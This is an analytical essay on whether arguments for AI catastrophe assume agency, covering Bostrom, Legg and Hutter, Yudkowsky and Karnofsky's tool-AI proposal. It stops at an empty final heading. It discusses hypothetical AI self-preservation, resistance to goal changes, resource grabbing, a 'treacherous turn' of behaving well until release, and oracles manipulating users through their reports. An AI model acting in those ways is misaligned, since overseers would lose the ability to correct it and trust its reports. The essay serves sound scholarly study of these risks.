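# Do arguments for AI catastrophe assume agency by defining intelligence as goal achievement?

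## The charge and the terms it turns on

Several well-known arguments hold that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sorts the scenarios into two pathways. In the first, people misuse AI or have accidents with it. In the second, which the paper describes as the more prominent concern in the literature, an AI system pursues goals that clash with human interests and becomes too capable for anyone to stop. Such a system is an agent, meaning that it acts in order to bring something about. Critics object that nobody has shown that such agents will exist. They charge that proponents define intelligence as success in achieving goals and then treat every highly intelligent system as goal-seeking, so their case for agency rests on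 a definition when it needs evidence or argument.

The shortest argument open to the charge has five steps:

1. People will build highly intelligent AI.
2. Intelligence is the achievement of goals.
3. So the highly intelligent AI will pursue goals.
4. Most goals reward gaining power.
5. So the highly intelligent AI will seek power.

The final step is that a highly intelligent AI that seeks power would probably get it at everyone else's expense, which would be a catastrophe. Published versions of the argument are longer and more guarded. For instance, Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) makes goal-directedness a separate premise and lists separate reasons for believing it. The short version is still useful because the weak step is easy to see in it.

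The move from step 2 to step 3 depends on what "the achievement of goals" means. It can mean that a system is able to achieve the goals people give it, or that the system has goals and pursues them. A system could have the ability without pursuing goals, just as a sharp knife in a drawer is able to cut but isn't trying to. Step 3 therefore follows only on the second reading.

Suppose a laboratory has a system that would probably reach any of ten thousand goals if someone directed it to that goal. This could be true even while the system sits idle. Step 3 requires a different claim, that the system already chooses what it does to achieve some goal. That doesn't follow from any number of claims about what the system would achieve if directed.

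A defender can close the gap by choosing a stronger definition of intelligence. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote a rough one from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which rates a thing's intelligence by how likely its actions are to get it "what it wants". Only things with wants can score on that scale, so step 3 now follows. But the new definition also changes step 1 from the claim that people will build very capable machines to the claim that they will build machines that want things and are very good at getting them. The gap is now in step 1, because a record of tasks done well does not establish this stronger claim on its own.

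### Capability and agency

Capability is what a system can do when someone uses or directs it, whether or not it pursues anything itself. Agency is a system's tendency to select actions because they bring about some outcome, and to keep doing so as circumstances change. Many writers call this goal-directedness.

A phone's route planner, for example, has more capability at finding routes than the driver who uses it, but the driver has the agency. In a second, the planner finds a faster way across an unfamiliar city than the driver could find in an hour, and it will do this for any destination. But it has no destination until someone types one in, and it stops once it has drawn the route. The driver may be a poor navigator, but she is trying to get to the hospital, and if the bridge is closed she will turn round, ask at a petrol station, or leave the car and walk.

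The same example shows that the difference between them may be small. A planner that recalculates after a wrong turn already behaves a bit more like something trying to reach a place, and one that controls the steering and brakes is close to being a driver.

Some of the researchers most worried about AI agents build on this distinction. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without acting on the world to achieve anything. The plan makes sense only if great capability can exist without agency. They also treat agency as a matter of degree, which depends on how strongly a system is directed at goals, how intelligent it is, and which actions are open to it (its "affordances"). In their example, a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but have no affordances.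 Their definition of "agency" is therefore broader than goal-directedness, which matters when comparing papers in this dispute.

Writers also disagree about whether to define agency by behaviour or by inner process. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines it by observable behaviour, as consistently steering outcomes toward a target despite obstacles. By this definition, a chess program has agency because it works toward checkmate whatever the opponent plays, whether or not it "wants" to win. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, looks at the inner process. What he calls agentic planning involves modelling how actions lead to outcomes and selecting actions whose outcomes rate highly by some set of criteria.

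The choice of definition matters to the argument because agency in the behavioural sense is common and often harmless. The chess program steers toward mate and has no goals outside the game, and Müller and Cannon ask how such a program would ever come to act outside it and endanger humanity. So showing that AI systems are agents in the chess program's sense is not yet enough to establish step 5. Carlsmith chose his narrower concept with step 5 in mind, to pick out the kind of thinking that would make the usefulness of power relevant to what a system does. Even so, he lists muddy abstractions in this area among the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, had the same difficulty with the empirical work, since evidence for goal-directedness is hard to review when nobody has defined the term well.

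### Two theses about agents

Step 4 condenses one of two named claims that usually appear together. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) states both in *The Superintelligent Will*.

The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". On this view, a superb reasoner could care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. If the thesis is true, being intelligent enough to be dangerous does not guarantee that a machine will want something decent. The thesis concerns only logical possibility, and Bostrom adds in a note that it does not imply that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligent agent the goal they had in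 mind.

The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain means are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is the plainest example. An agent whose final goal extends into the future can do more to achieve it if the agent continues to exist, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own survival. It has a similar reason to prevent anyone from changing its goal, because it would then stop working toward the current one. Resources and greater intelligence also help with nearly every goal. To have these reasons and act on them, an agent needs only a goal and enough skill at reasoning to notice what would serve it. It doesn't need to be malicious or fear death.

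The orthogonality thesis leaves a machine's final goal open, but the instrumental convergence thesis lets us predict some of its behaviour without knowing that goal. According to Gallow's draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?*, Bostrom takes the two theses as reasons to think that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence.

Both theses, however, are about agents. The orthogonality thesis covers "possible agents", and instrumental convergence is a prediction about what "many intelligent agents" will pursue. A route planner, however good, is not an agent, so it can't be a counterexample to either thesis. Applying them to the AI that people actually build requires the further premise that this AI will be an agent with goals far enough in the future for survival and resources to be useful. The dispute is about where that premise comes from.

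### Three versions of the charge

Critics mean different things when they say that the argument for AI catastrophe assumes agency without arguing for it, and a reply that answers one complaint can leave another unanswered.

The bluntest complaint is that these arguments make AI systems agents by definition. If someone defines "bird" to include only animals that fly, then "all birds fly" is true, but we still don't know whether penguins fly. Similarly, if a system must pursue goals to count as intelligent, then every intelligent system pursues goals, but we still don't know whether an AI company's next product will be intelligent in that sense. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) finds this pattern in definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. It argues that these definitions treat general intelligence as an ability that shows itself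 through agency, so building AGI seems to require building an artificial agent. Such a definition is acceptable in itself, but answering the complaint requires an independent reason to expect that real systems will meet it, such as facts about what customers pay for or what training does to a neural network.

Other critics see an equivocation, in which one word has different meanings in two premises. In the penguin example, the arguer counts birds by their feathers and then predicts their behaviour from the definition that requires flight. In the five-step argument, these critics say, "intelligent" means capable in step 1, where the evidence is about performance, but capable and goal-seeking by step 3. No single meaning of the word lets the evidence offered support every step, though each step looks true when read alone.

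Müller and Cannon make an objection of this form, but with a different pair of meanings for "intelligence". They reconstruct the case for existential risk from two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. They argue that losing control is credible only if the AI has general intelligence like the human kind, which includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them, whereas orthogonality is credible only if the AI has instrumental intelligence, which finds means to ends it never questions. If they are right, the two premises cannot be combined. But an AI with either kind of intelligence might be an agent, so their paper is more useful for the logical form of the charge than for its conclusion about agency.

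A defender of the argument can avoid equivocation by keeping to one meaning of "intelligence", but must then argue separately for step 3 if the word means capability alone, or for step 1 if it also includes agency. Equivocation is still possible when the premise about agency is explicit. Grace states goal-directedness as a separate premise and points out that "goal-directed" may itself shift in meaning. Businesses may well favour systems that work toward an objective in some loose sense, but it is unclear whether this is the same property as the consistent maximizing that would give a system a reason to control everything within reach.

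The remaining version of the charge is that the argument overlooks some kinds of AI system, and it can hold even when the terms are carefully defined. Economists and AI researchers often model a decision-maker as a rational agent, which picks the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probability. An analyst who starts from this model may reason correctly and still have studied only one kind of machine. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects that the model puts intelligence into a "mind-shaped slot" and that most possible intelligent systems lie outside it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reject the notion of AI as an agent in determining its own future. To answer this version, a defender has to examine the neglected designs. They might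 become agents once people put them to serious use, lose out to agents in the market, or cause a catastrophe without being agents. Each of these answers needs evidence about machines and the people who build them, because a definition can't establish it.

Replies to the charge are therefore of two kinds. Some give other reasons to expect agents. Bengio and colleagues, for example, argue that competition between companies and between countries selects for more agentic AI, while other arguments draw on the mathematics of consistent choice or the effects of training. The second kind of reply doesn't assume that AI will be an agent, because a sufficiently capable system is dangerous in the hands of a person with bad aims. Swoboda and colleagues describe a case in which such a person uses AI to design a pathogen deadlier than any found in nature.

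## Intelligence defined as achieving goals, 2007 to 2026

The best-known version of step 2, that intelligence is the achievement of goals, comes from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The two computer scientists wanted a definition that would fit people, dogs, robots and chatbots. They looked for what psychologists' definitions had in common and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition does not specify which goals. Müller and Cannon's notion of instrumental intelligence is similar.

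Legg and Hutter could have left goals out of their definition of intelligence. One definition they discuss, which 52 experts signed, lists abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning from experience, and doesn't mention goals. Legg and Hutter replied that these abilities matter because they help us achieve goals. They preferred to define intelligence by its effects, since a machine might get the same effects from abilities that no human has.

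### The 2007 measure

Their formula turns the definition into a number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ

- π is the system under test, which they call an agent. Formally it is only a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game of chess. It receives the system's actions and sends back observations and rewards. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
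- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the system can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for most.
- Υ (upsilon) is the weighted total, the system's "universal intelligence".

The sum has infinitely many terms and no computer can calculate K exactly, but a simplified version with three environments shows how the scoring works. Suppose the environments are quizzes with descriptions one, two and three bits long.

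| Quiz | K(μ) | Weight | Expected reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| B | 2 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| C | 3 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | | 0.75 |

Two different systems could earn these rewards. One is a fixed question-answerer, which maps each question to an answer and stops. The other is a planner, which models the quiz, works out which answers will earn the most, and gives those. Both score 0.75, because only the rewards enter the sum. Legg and Hutter intended this. They discuss the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which seems intelligent but only looks up its answers in an enormous table. They reply that if such a table did well in a wide enough range of environments, it would count as very intelligent, however absurd its design.

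The question-answerer does well on quizzes, but other environments require a system to give up reward now to gain more later. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where the player can rest at the bottom for a small reward or climb for none. After climbing, the player slides down for a reward sixteen times what resting would have given in that turn. A system that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, while one that looks two rewards ahead climbs. The full sum includes every environment of this kind, so a system with a very high score must be able to obtain reward in a huge range of circumstances, which makes it an agent by the behavioural definition. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer can run, has the highest possible score. It always picks the action with the greatest expected future reward.

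A system can steer toward a target and still score low on universal intelligence. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue worked toward checkmate whatever its opponent played, but it could do nothing else, so its score is very low. A simple program that records which actions have led to reward, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher.

A very high score is therefore evidence of agency in the behavioural sense, but not of the inner process that Carlsmith calls agentic planning, because a big enough table with "climb" in the right row scores as well on the slide as a planner. A table covering so many environments would be far too large to build, so perhaps any real machine with a very high score would have to plan. That claim about engineering is plausible but needs its own argument, because it isn't part of the definition.

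A high score also doesn't show that the system has a goal of its own, because in this framework the reward comes from the environment. Legg and Hutter consider putting the reward inside the system, as pain is inside a person, but a system in control of its own rewards could give itself the maximum all the time. They suggest that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system alongside the agent and the environment. They also mention environments that give the maximum reward whatever the system does. AIXI receives the same reward there as a program that does nothing, so we cannot infer from the score how a highly intelligent system behaves when its actions don't affect its reward.

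Legg and Hutter go further in their prose than in their formula, writing that intelligence comes into effect when an agent "has an objective that it actively pursues". They allow that something could perhaps be intelligent without any objective, but they set the case aside because nobody could observe its intelligence, which would be "of no practical consequence". Setting it aside is sensible when designing a test but less sensible when assessing risk, because a laboratory's idle system could have great practical consequence as soon as someone directed it.

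The score also depends on the choice of weights. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link they draw between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this justification. Suppose a rival system earns 0.6, 1 and 1 on the three quizzes. Its weighted score is 0.675, so it loses to the systems with 0.75. If all three quizzes counted equally, it would win, with an average of 0.87 against 0.83. Equal weights are impossible for the full sum, which has infinitely many terms, but the example shows that the ranking of two machines can change when only the weights change.

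### Optimization power

In his 2008 post *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has since become one of the most prominent advocates of the view that advanced AI would kill everyone, proposed a measure based on outcomes instead of rewards. The measure uses a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst, and the probability that an outcome picked at random would rank at least as high as the one that happened. Each halving of that probability adds one bit of optimization power.

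Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely routes across a city, and a route planner chooses the fourth fastest. Four routes, or one in 256, are at least that fast, so the planner's optimization power is log₂(1024/4) = 8 bits. Now reverse the ranking, for a tourist who wants the slowest route. The same route ranks 1,021st, and the score falls to log₂(1024/1021), or about 0.004 bits. The planner did the same thing in both cases, so its optimization power depends on the preference ordering used to measure it and is undefined without one.

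Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which he distinguished from optimization power. An intelligent system, by this definition, achieves narrowly specified outcomes in many different fields while using few resources. According to a LessWrong summary of his post *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), intelligence is optimization power divided by the resources used, or by the optimization that had already gone into building the system.

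Yudkowsky wanted efficiency in the definition because of natural selection. It has produced superbly optimized animals, but it took 3.85 billion years, and he thought human engineers with as much time and as many experiments would do far better. He soon admitted that dividing optimization power by the resources used was "handwaving". In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), he compares a mind that gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion calculations with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratio is the same, but he thought the second mind was probably better designed. It matters more for the charge of assuming agency that he counts natural selection as an optimizer even though it has no model of the world and no plans, because this means optimization power cannot by itself be a sign of agentic planning.

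A commenter called Toby gave an even simpler case. A program has to print ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours differ. Only all ones and all zeros qualify, so a program that prints either string scores 9,999,999 bits. Another program has to print ten million digits that form a pleasant song when played as an audio file. It scores less because many more strings would do, although composing the song is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because a person sees the solution at once and can write a short program for it. Someone guessing blindly would find it harder than the second. Yudkowsky was defending the score as a measure of how rare good outcomes are, but his reply also implies that the programmer did the clever part, and that a few lines of code can have enormous optimization power without being anything like an agent.

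### Whose preferences set the score

The preference ordering could come from the system, from the person using it, or from an observer trying to explain what the system does. The strength of the charge that the definition assumes agency depends on which of these is the source.

If the preference ordering is the system's own, the measure assumes agency, or something close to it, because only a system with preferences can have a score. Yudkowsky introduced the idea in this form. If he thinks you are a powerful intelligence and knows something about what you want, he predicts that you will "steer reality into regions that are higher in your preference ordering". That is reasonable for a being with preferences. The charge of assuming agency applies when someone shows that a machine is powerful by testing it on tasks people have set, then makes the same prediction about it. The results show how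 well the machine does by people's rankings, which is no evidence that it has a ranking of its own.

If the ordering is the user's, a high score shows only that the system is good at getting what the user wants. The planner scores 8 bits by the driver's wish to arrive soon, and it would score the same if it had no preferences at all. Most test results for AI systems are of this kind, since benchmark designers decide what counts as a right answer. "Intelligent" then means capable, and step 3 needs separate support. Drexler goes further and argues that optimizing a system hard for a particular task can constrain what it does.

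An ordering supplied by an observer is the hardest case for the critics, because it makes agency a hypothesis that evidence can support or undermine. Yudkowsky wanted to recognize intelligence by observation, so he held that we cannot always start by assuming that a system has "any utility function at all" (a preference ordering with numbers attached). The danger is that an observer can wait to see which of the 1,024 routes the planner takes, then rank that route first and award the full 10 bits.

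As a safeguard, Yudkowsky requires that talk of goals shorten the whole description of events. Singling out one route among 1,024 takes 10 bits, so the invented ranking takes as many bits to state as it saves. A rule such as "it takes one of the four fastest routes" can shorten the description because it applies to every journey. It cuts the bits needed to record the planner's choice from 10 to 2 per journey, since only four routes remain possible. Over a hundred journeys, that saves 800 bits, probably far more than it takes to state the rule.

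Another commenter pointed out that even a good score is not always evidence of an optimizer. It is evidence only if the score is more probable with an optimizer than without one. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

Yudkowsky adds the condition that there is no better description that leaves out optimization. If a coin always lands heads, we can say so, and we gain nothing by adding that it wants to. An engineer who has the planner's source code may likewise be able to predict its routes without attributing goals to it. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to attribute goals even to humans. So on his account, whether it makes sense to call something an optimizer depends partly on how much the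 observer knows.

An observer who passes these tests has a real argument for agency, but only as far as the evidence goes. A hundred journeys support the prediction that the planner will find a fast route on the next one, but not that it would stop someone from switching it off, because the ranking that explains the journeys covers only routes. To predict resistance, the observer would need a ranking that also covers the planner's own survival, and some behaviour that this ranking explains better than the simpler one does.

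### Predicting, steering and the 2026 report

Steering is still central to Yudkowsky's account. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book, he and Nate Soares describe intelligence as two kinds of work: predicting what one will observe, and steering, which means finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. We can grade a weather model's predictions by comparing them with the weather, whether or not the model wants anything. The dispute arises with steering, where we also have to ask who chose the outcome. An autopilot that brings a plane to the airport the pilot selected has steered well, but a hijacker who brings it to a different airport may have steered just as well. Because both may be equally skilled at steering, that skill can't explain why the hijacker is dangerous and the autopilot is useful.

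Legg and Hutter later co-wrote a Google DeepMind report that makes a similar division. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which covers how AI might develop after it reaches human level, explains AIXI as a predictor joined to a planner. The predictor considers every computable hypothesis about the environment, favours the simple ones and updates on what it observes. The planner uses the resulting predictions to choose actions. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict internet text can be seen as a rough approximation of the predictor. Following AIXI's design, getting "a general agent" would then require adding explicit planning and decision-making. They leave open how far models that are further trained with rewards learn to make decisions without that addition.

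The 2007 measure still guides the report, although the report says it does not use the measure literally. It defines AGI as a system that performs at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it would take perhaps a tenth of the time. Both definitions set standards of performance and include no condition about what the system wants.

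Genewein and colleagues come close to answering the charge directly when they discuss whether AGI has to be "agentic". They note that discussions of AGI and ASI often assume a system that plans autonomously and pursues long-term goals, but write that "it is theoretically possible to decouple high-level cognitive capability from agency". Their main example is an oracle, a system that answers questions, potentially at a superintelligent level, and pursues no goals of its own. They also mention the "Scientist AI" proposal. They conclude that AI "may not strictly require an agentic formulation to achieve superhuman performence". They still expect the systems with the greatest impact to be fully autonomous agents, but they base this on economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight rather than on the meaning of "intelligence".

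This concession is significant because both people who wrote the definition are among the paper's authors. However, it only concerns what is possible in theory, and they qualify it in the next paragraph. They write that a language model that answers questions in a persistent world is an agent whose actions consist of text. Even if its only goal were to minimize its future prediction errors, it would have an incentive to make the world more predictable, or to manipulate people into asking questions with more predictable answers.

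The qualification uses "agent" in the broad sense of the 2007 formula, where anything that produces outputs counts. Legg and Hutter's examples include an algorithm that generates the digits of the square root of *e*. An oracle can be an agent in this sense without pursuing any goal. The worry about manipulation applies only if the oracle chooses its answers for their effect on its later errors. An oracle that gives its best answer to each question regardless of what happens next has no incentive to do this. Whether a real question-answering system would be like this depends on how its developers train it, which the definition of intelligence doesn't specify.

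Elsewhere, the report uses instrumental convergence to consider what goals an ASI might pursue. That reasoning works for an ASI that has a goal to complete, but not for the report's superintelligent oracle, which could be just as capable. A reader who remembers only that ASI means vastly superhuman performance could easily apply the reasoning to both.

A very high score on the 2007 measure implies that a system can obtain whatever reward its environment offers, and high optimization power implies that the outcome ranks high in somebody's preferences. Neither implies that the system keeps the same goal from one situation to the next and pursues it even when nobody has asked it to. The argument for catastrophe needs this as a separate premise, because an agent like that would have reasons to preserve itself and gather resources.

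## Bostrom's argument and the first tool objection, 2012 to 2014

The critics usually target an argument by Nick Bostrom. In 2012 he published its two theses about agents, orthogonality and instrumental convergence. In 2014 he used them in a book to argue that superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction.

In the 2012 paper, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defines a superintelligence as an intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". He adds that this definition leaves open how the superintelligence works internally.

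Neither account requires a system to have goals. A route planner does means-ends reasoning, but the driver chooses the destination. A system might exceed human performance in nearly every domain by answering whatever people asked. So the simplest version of the charge, that the definition makes every intelligent system an agent, doesn't apply to Bostrom, though he may still assume agency elsewhere without arguing for it.

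### Where the agent comes in

The argument of the book has five main steps:

1. The first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could effectively oppose it.
2. Its final goals would then determine what happens to the world.
3. Those goals need not include anything people value (orthogonality). A pointless goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would even be easier to build in.
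4. An agent with a goal like that would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats to itself (instrumental convergence).
5. Humans might be a threat, and their bodies and surroundings contain useful resources, so humanity could quickly become extinct.

The assumption of agency enters between steps 1 and 2. Bostrom ends his chapter on the powers of a superintelligence by distinguishing what it could do from what it would do, since someone with great powers may choose not to use them. He could naturally have asked here whether a superintelligence has to pursue anything at all, but he asks what it would want. He starts the next chapter with the question "But what will its goals be?" At this point in the book, he assumes that it has goals, without a definition or an argument to support this.

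In the 2012 paper, Bostrom's reasoning about self-preservation also assumes an agent. It starts with "Suppose that an agent has some final goal", so anyone who uses the paper to predict what real AI will do has to add the premise that the AI will be an agent.

One of Bostrom's footnotes shows why the condition matters. He imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. If it maximizes expected utility and has nothing better to do, it can keep acquiring resources after making them, because it can always make success slightly more probable by using those resources to check the paperclips again. A machine that makes 32 paperclips and then switches itself off could be just as good at making paperclips, but it has no use for the extra resources because it isn't trying to make anything more probable.

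Bostrom does give some reasons to expect an AI to have goals. He thinks a digital intelligence built by copying a human brain in detail might inherit the person's motives. Its agency would then come from the person copied, not from a definition of intelligence. He also expects that a programmer in a hurry would install a simple goal, because simple goals are easier to code and for an AI to learn. This helps explain which goal an AI would have, but only if it is designed to have one.

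Later defenders have also tended to assume a goal from the start. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that the case for existential risk needs only instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to ends. His main example is an AI that someone has programmed to maximize paperclip production. Instrumental intelligence seems enough to make that AI dangerous, but the programmer supplied its goal.

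The book's presupposition is easy to miss. In his 2019 Slate Star Codex review of Drexler's report, the blogger Scott Alexander recalled that when he read *Superintelligence* in 2014, it hadn't occurred to him that a system could be highly capable without being an agent. By 2019 the idea seemed like common sense to him, and he found it worrying that he had missed it. Some of his readers pointed out that people had debated it years earlier.

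### Karnofsky's map service

That debate began in May 2012, the month Bostrom's paper appeared. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on the forum LessWrong. It explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, the charity where Yudkowsky worked. Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute seemed to assume any AGI would have to be an agent. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Tool AI* credits him with coining the term "tool AI" for the non-agent alternative.

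Holden Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It scores several routes on factors such as distance and traffic, then displays the best. If he doesn't like the result, he changes the settings or ignores it. He accepted that its behaviour could be described as maximizing some quantity, since any behaviour can be. But he argued that no such quantity drives the whole system, so there is no reason for it to trick him.

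Karnofsky described the difference as a choice between two sets of instructions:

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action would maximize parameter P, given the existing data | The same |
| Step 2 | Show the user that action, its likely effects and other high-scoring actions | Carry out that action |

The first step, which contains all the intelligence, is the same for tools and agents. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can make the first as powerful as they like and still choose what the second does. Danger then depends on that choice and does not follow from intelligence alone. Karnofsky thought tools could be dangerous too, but much less so than agents.

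Karnofsky thought earlier writers on oracles had usually pictured an agent locked in a box, or one carefully designed to want to help. His tool would want nothing, which he expected to make experiments safer and more informative. An agent with bad goals has a reason to behave well until its developers release it, a danger Bostrom later called the "treacherous turn". A tool that only scores and displays options has no such reason, so its test results are better evidence of how it will behave later.

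Karnofsky also made an early, explicit version of the charge that arguments for AI catastrophe assume agency by definition. Stephen Omohundro had argued before Bostrom that advanced AI would seek survival and resources. Karnofsky noticed that Omohundro's 2008 paper defines an artificial intelligence as a system with "goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". He wrote that the disputed premise seemed to be embedded in this definition. The criticism is fair to Omohundro's paper. Critics understandably extend it to Bostrom, who credits Omohundro as a pioneer of instrumental convergence, but Bostrom dropped that definition.

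Karnofsky expected three replies. The first was that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this would produce an agent. He answered that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool. The second was that a tool would need to collect data, which means acting on the world. He answered that it could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more, and that people could give it more freedom as they saw its recommendations work. The third was that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He answered that such people would probably ignore the institute's safety theories too, so security measures would be needed to stop them.

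His positive case was weaker. He argued that tools should be our "default picture" of AGI because nearly all existing software can run as a tool. But the separation of steps he found in a map service might not exist in a much more powerful system, and he said he was not highly confident that intelligence always involves it.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered later that year. His reply made four main points, and none of them was that intelligence means having goals.

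He argued that building a safe tool would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent. Either would need, for instance, a predictive model of the world and some way of picking out the user within that model. This claim about design bears on whether the institute's research would be wasted, but two machines can share most of their parts and still differ in whether they pursue goals.

Yudkowsky's most important point was that a system that only makes suggestions is much harder to specify safely than it sounds. In Karnofsky and Tallinn's *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011), Karnofsky had sketched the tool as a short program that works out what the user wants, predicts the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action that scores best. Yudkowsky objected that no program can go through every possible action. Even route planners use methods that shorten the search, and some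 of these guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best one.

On harder problems, someone has to invent the shortcuts. Yudkowsky's example was Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves any position in 20 or fewer. To improve on human solutions to such problems, a tool would have to do original computer science and write its own code. That would make it much less like a map service but not yet an agent, because a program could do all this research, print the solution and stop. Yudkowsky would still need to show that a system managing its own research would start choosing actions for their effects outside the calculation.

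The reporting step has a different problem, which is that many plans are far harder to check than a route that a driver can compare with the map. If Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves. In Yudkowsky's other example, the tool recommends a DNA sequence that will produce a protein that cures cancer. People cannot confirm that the protein will fold as the tool predicts, so they have to either trust the plan or not use it.

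This is the strongest part of the reply because it works even if the tool has no goals. Karnofsky's safeguard is that a person decides what to do, which helps little if the person can't tell a good plan from a disastrous one. This challenges the safety of tools but gives no reason to think they would be agents. *Tools versus agents*, another reply to the proposal, describes an easier case, in which a superintelligent tool's list of options is full of plans for killing or lobotomizing everyone. The post concedes that people could read such a list and correct the tool. That works for "kill all humans with nukes", where the flaw is obvious, but not for a DNA sequence with a flaw that nobody can see.

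Yudkowsky thought that the obvious remedy, requiring plans that people can understand, would cause new trouble, and he borrowed an example from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that the disease is incurable and that the patient will soon die. The patient believes the report and commits suicide, so the report has fulfilled the request by getting rid of the disease at no cost.

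The example works only if the tool chooses its words for their effect on the patient. Karnofsky's tool doesn't do this, because its second step summarizes a completed calculation. But in the cancer case, people would struggle to follow a fixed summary. Karnofsky therefore has to choose between a report that may be too complicated to use and one that the tool has optimized to influence its reader, which brings back the risk of manipulation. The second kind of tool has some agency as a result of a design decision its builders made to keep it useful.

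In the comments, Karnofsky asked whether a version of AIXI could display its predictions without acting on them. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI's hypotheses predict only its own inputs. He said a hypothesis might represent the world internally as atoms, or as something no human would recognize, and the programmers would have no way to tell which, so they could not simply read off what a plan would do to people. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't think as he does either, yet its interface makes the results usable. Yudkowsky responded that the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms and would be much harder to explain. Karnofsky suspected that its developers did have good ways to see why it made its recommendations. They ended up disagreeing about how often developers can make software comprehensible, and a definition of intelligence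 could not settle that question.

Yudkowsky also denied that the tool was so obvious a solution that the institute had been negligent in not discussing it. He noted that AI pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky hadn't proposed it, and that other researchers each had their own favourite solution. This argument defends the institute's priorities but gives no reason to expect agents. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, had read Karnofsky's draft and conceded more. He listed the tool objection among the complaints that were "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing".

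Yudkowsky also challenged the claim that software normally gives advice. Computers reallocate memory without the user's permission, cars change the fuel mix without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Human approval would take too much time or effort, or add too little. This is a claim about usefulness, and the later argument that agents will outcompete tools developed from it. The examples are good evidence that people will let machines act. But a fuel controller acts without approval and still has no reason to resist being switched off, so Karnofsky's distinction between displaying an action and carrying it out does not identify the kind of agency that the catastrophe argument depends on.

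The remaining point was that choosing between tools and agents is a job for specialists, who could work out what people gain when a human has to review a plan before it is carried out. If so, Karnofsky was too quick to call tools safer, but the specialists might still agree with him.

Yudkowsky had come closer to arguing from a definition in an earlier post, *Dreams of Friendliness*, which Karnofsky quotes. Yudkowsky wrote that even an AI that only answers questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to pick good answers from a vast number of possible ones. This is the idea behind optimization power, and it shows that the calculation has a target. Google Maps also has a target, since it has to pick fast routes from a vast number of slow ones. Karnofsky likewise replied that modern software already does powerful optimization in tool mode.

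### Bostrom's answer in *Superintelligence*

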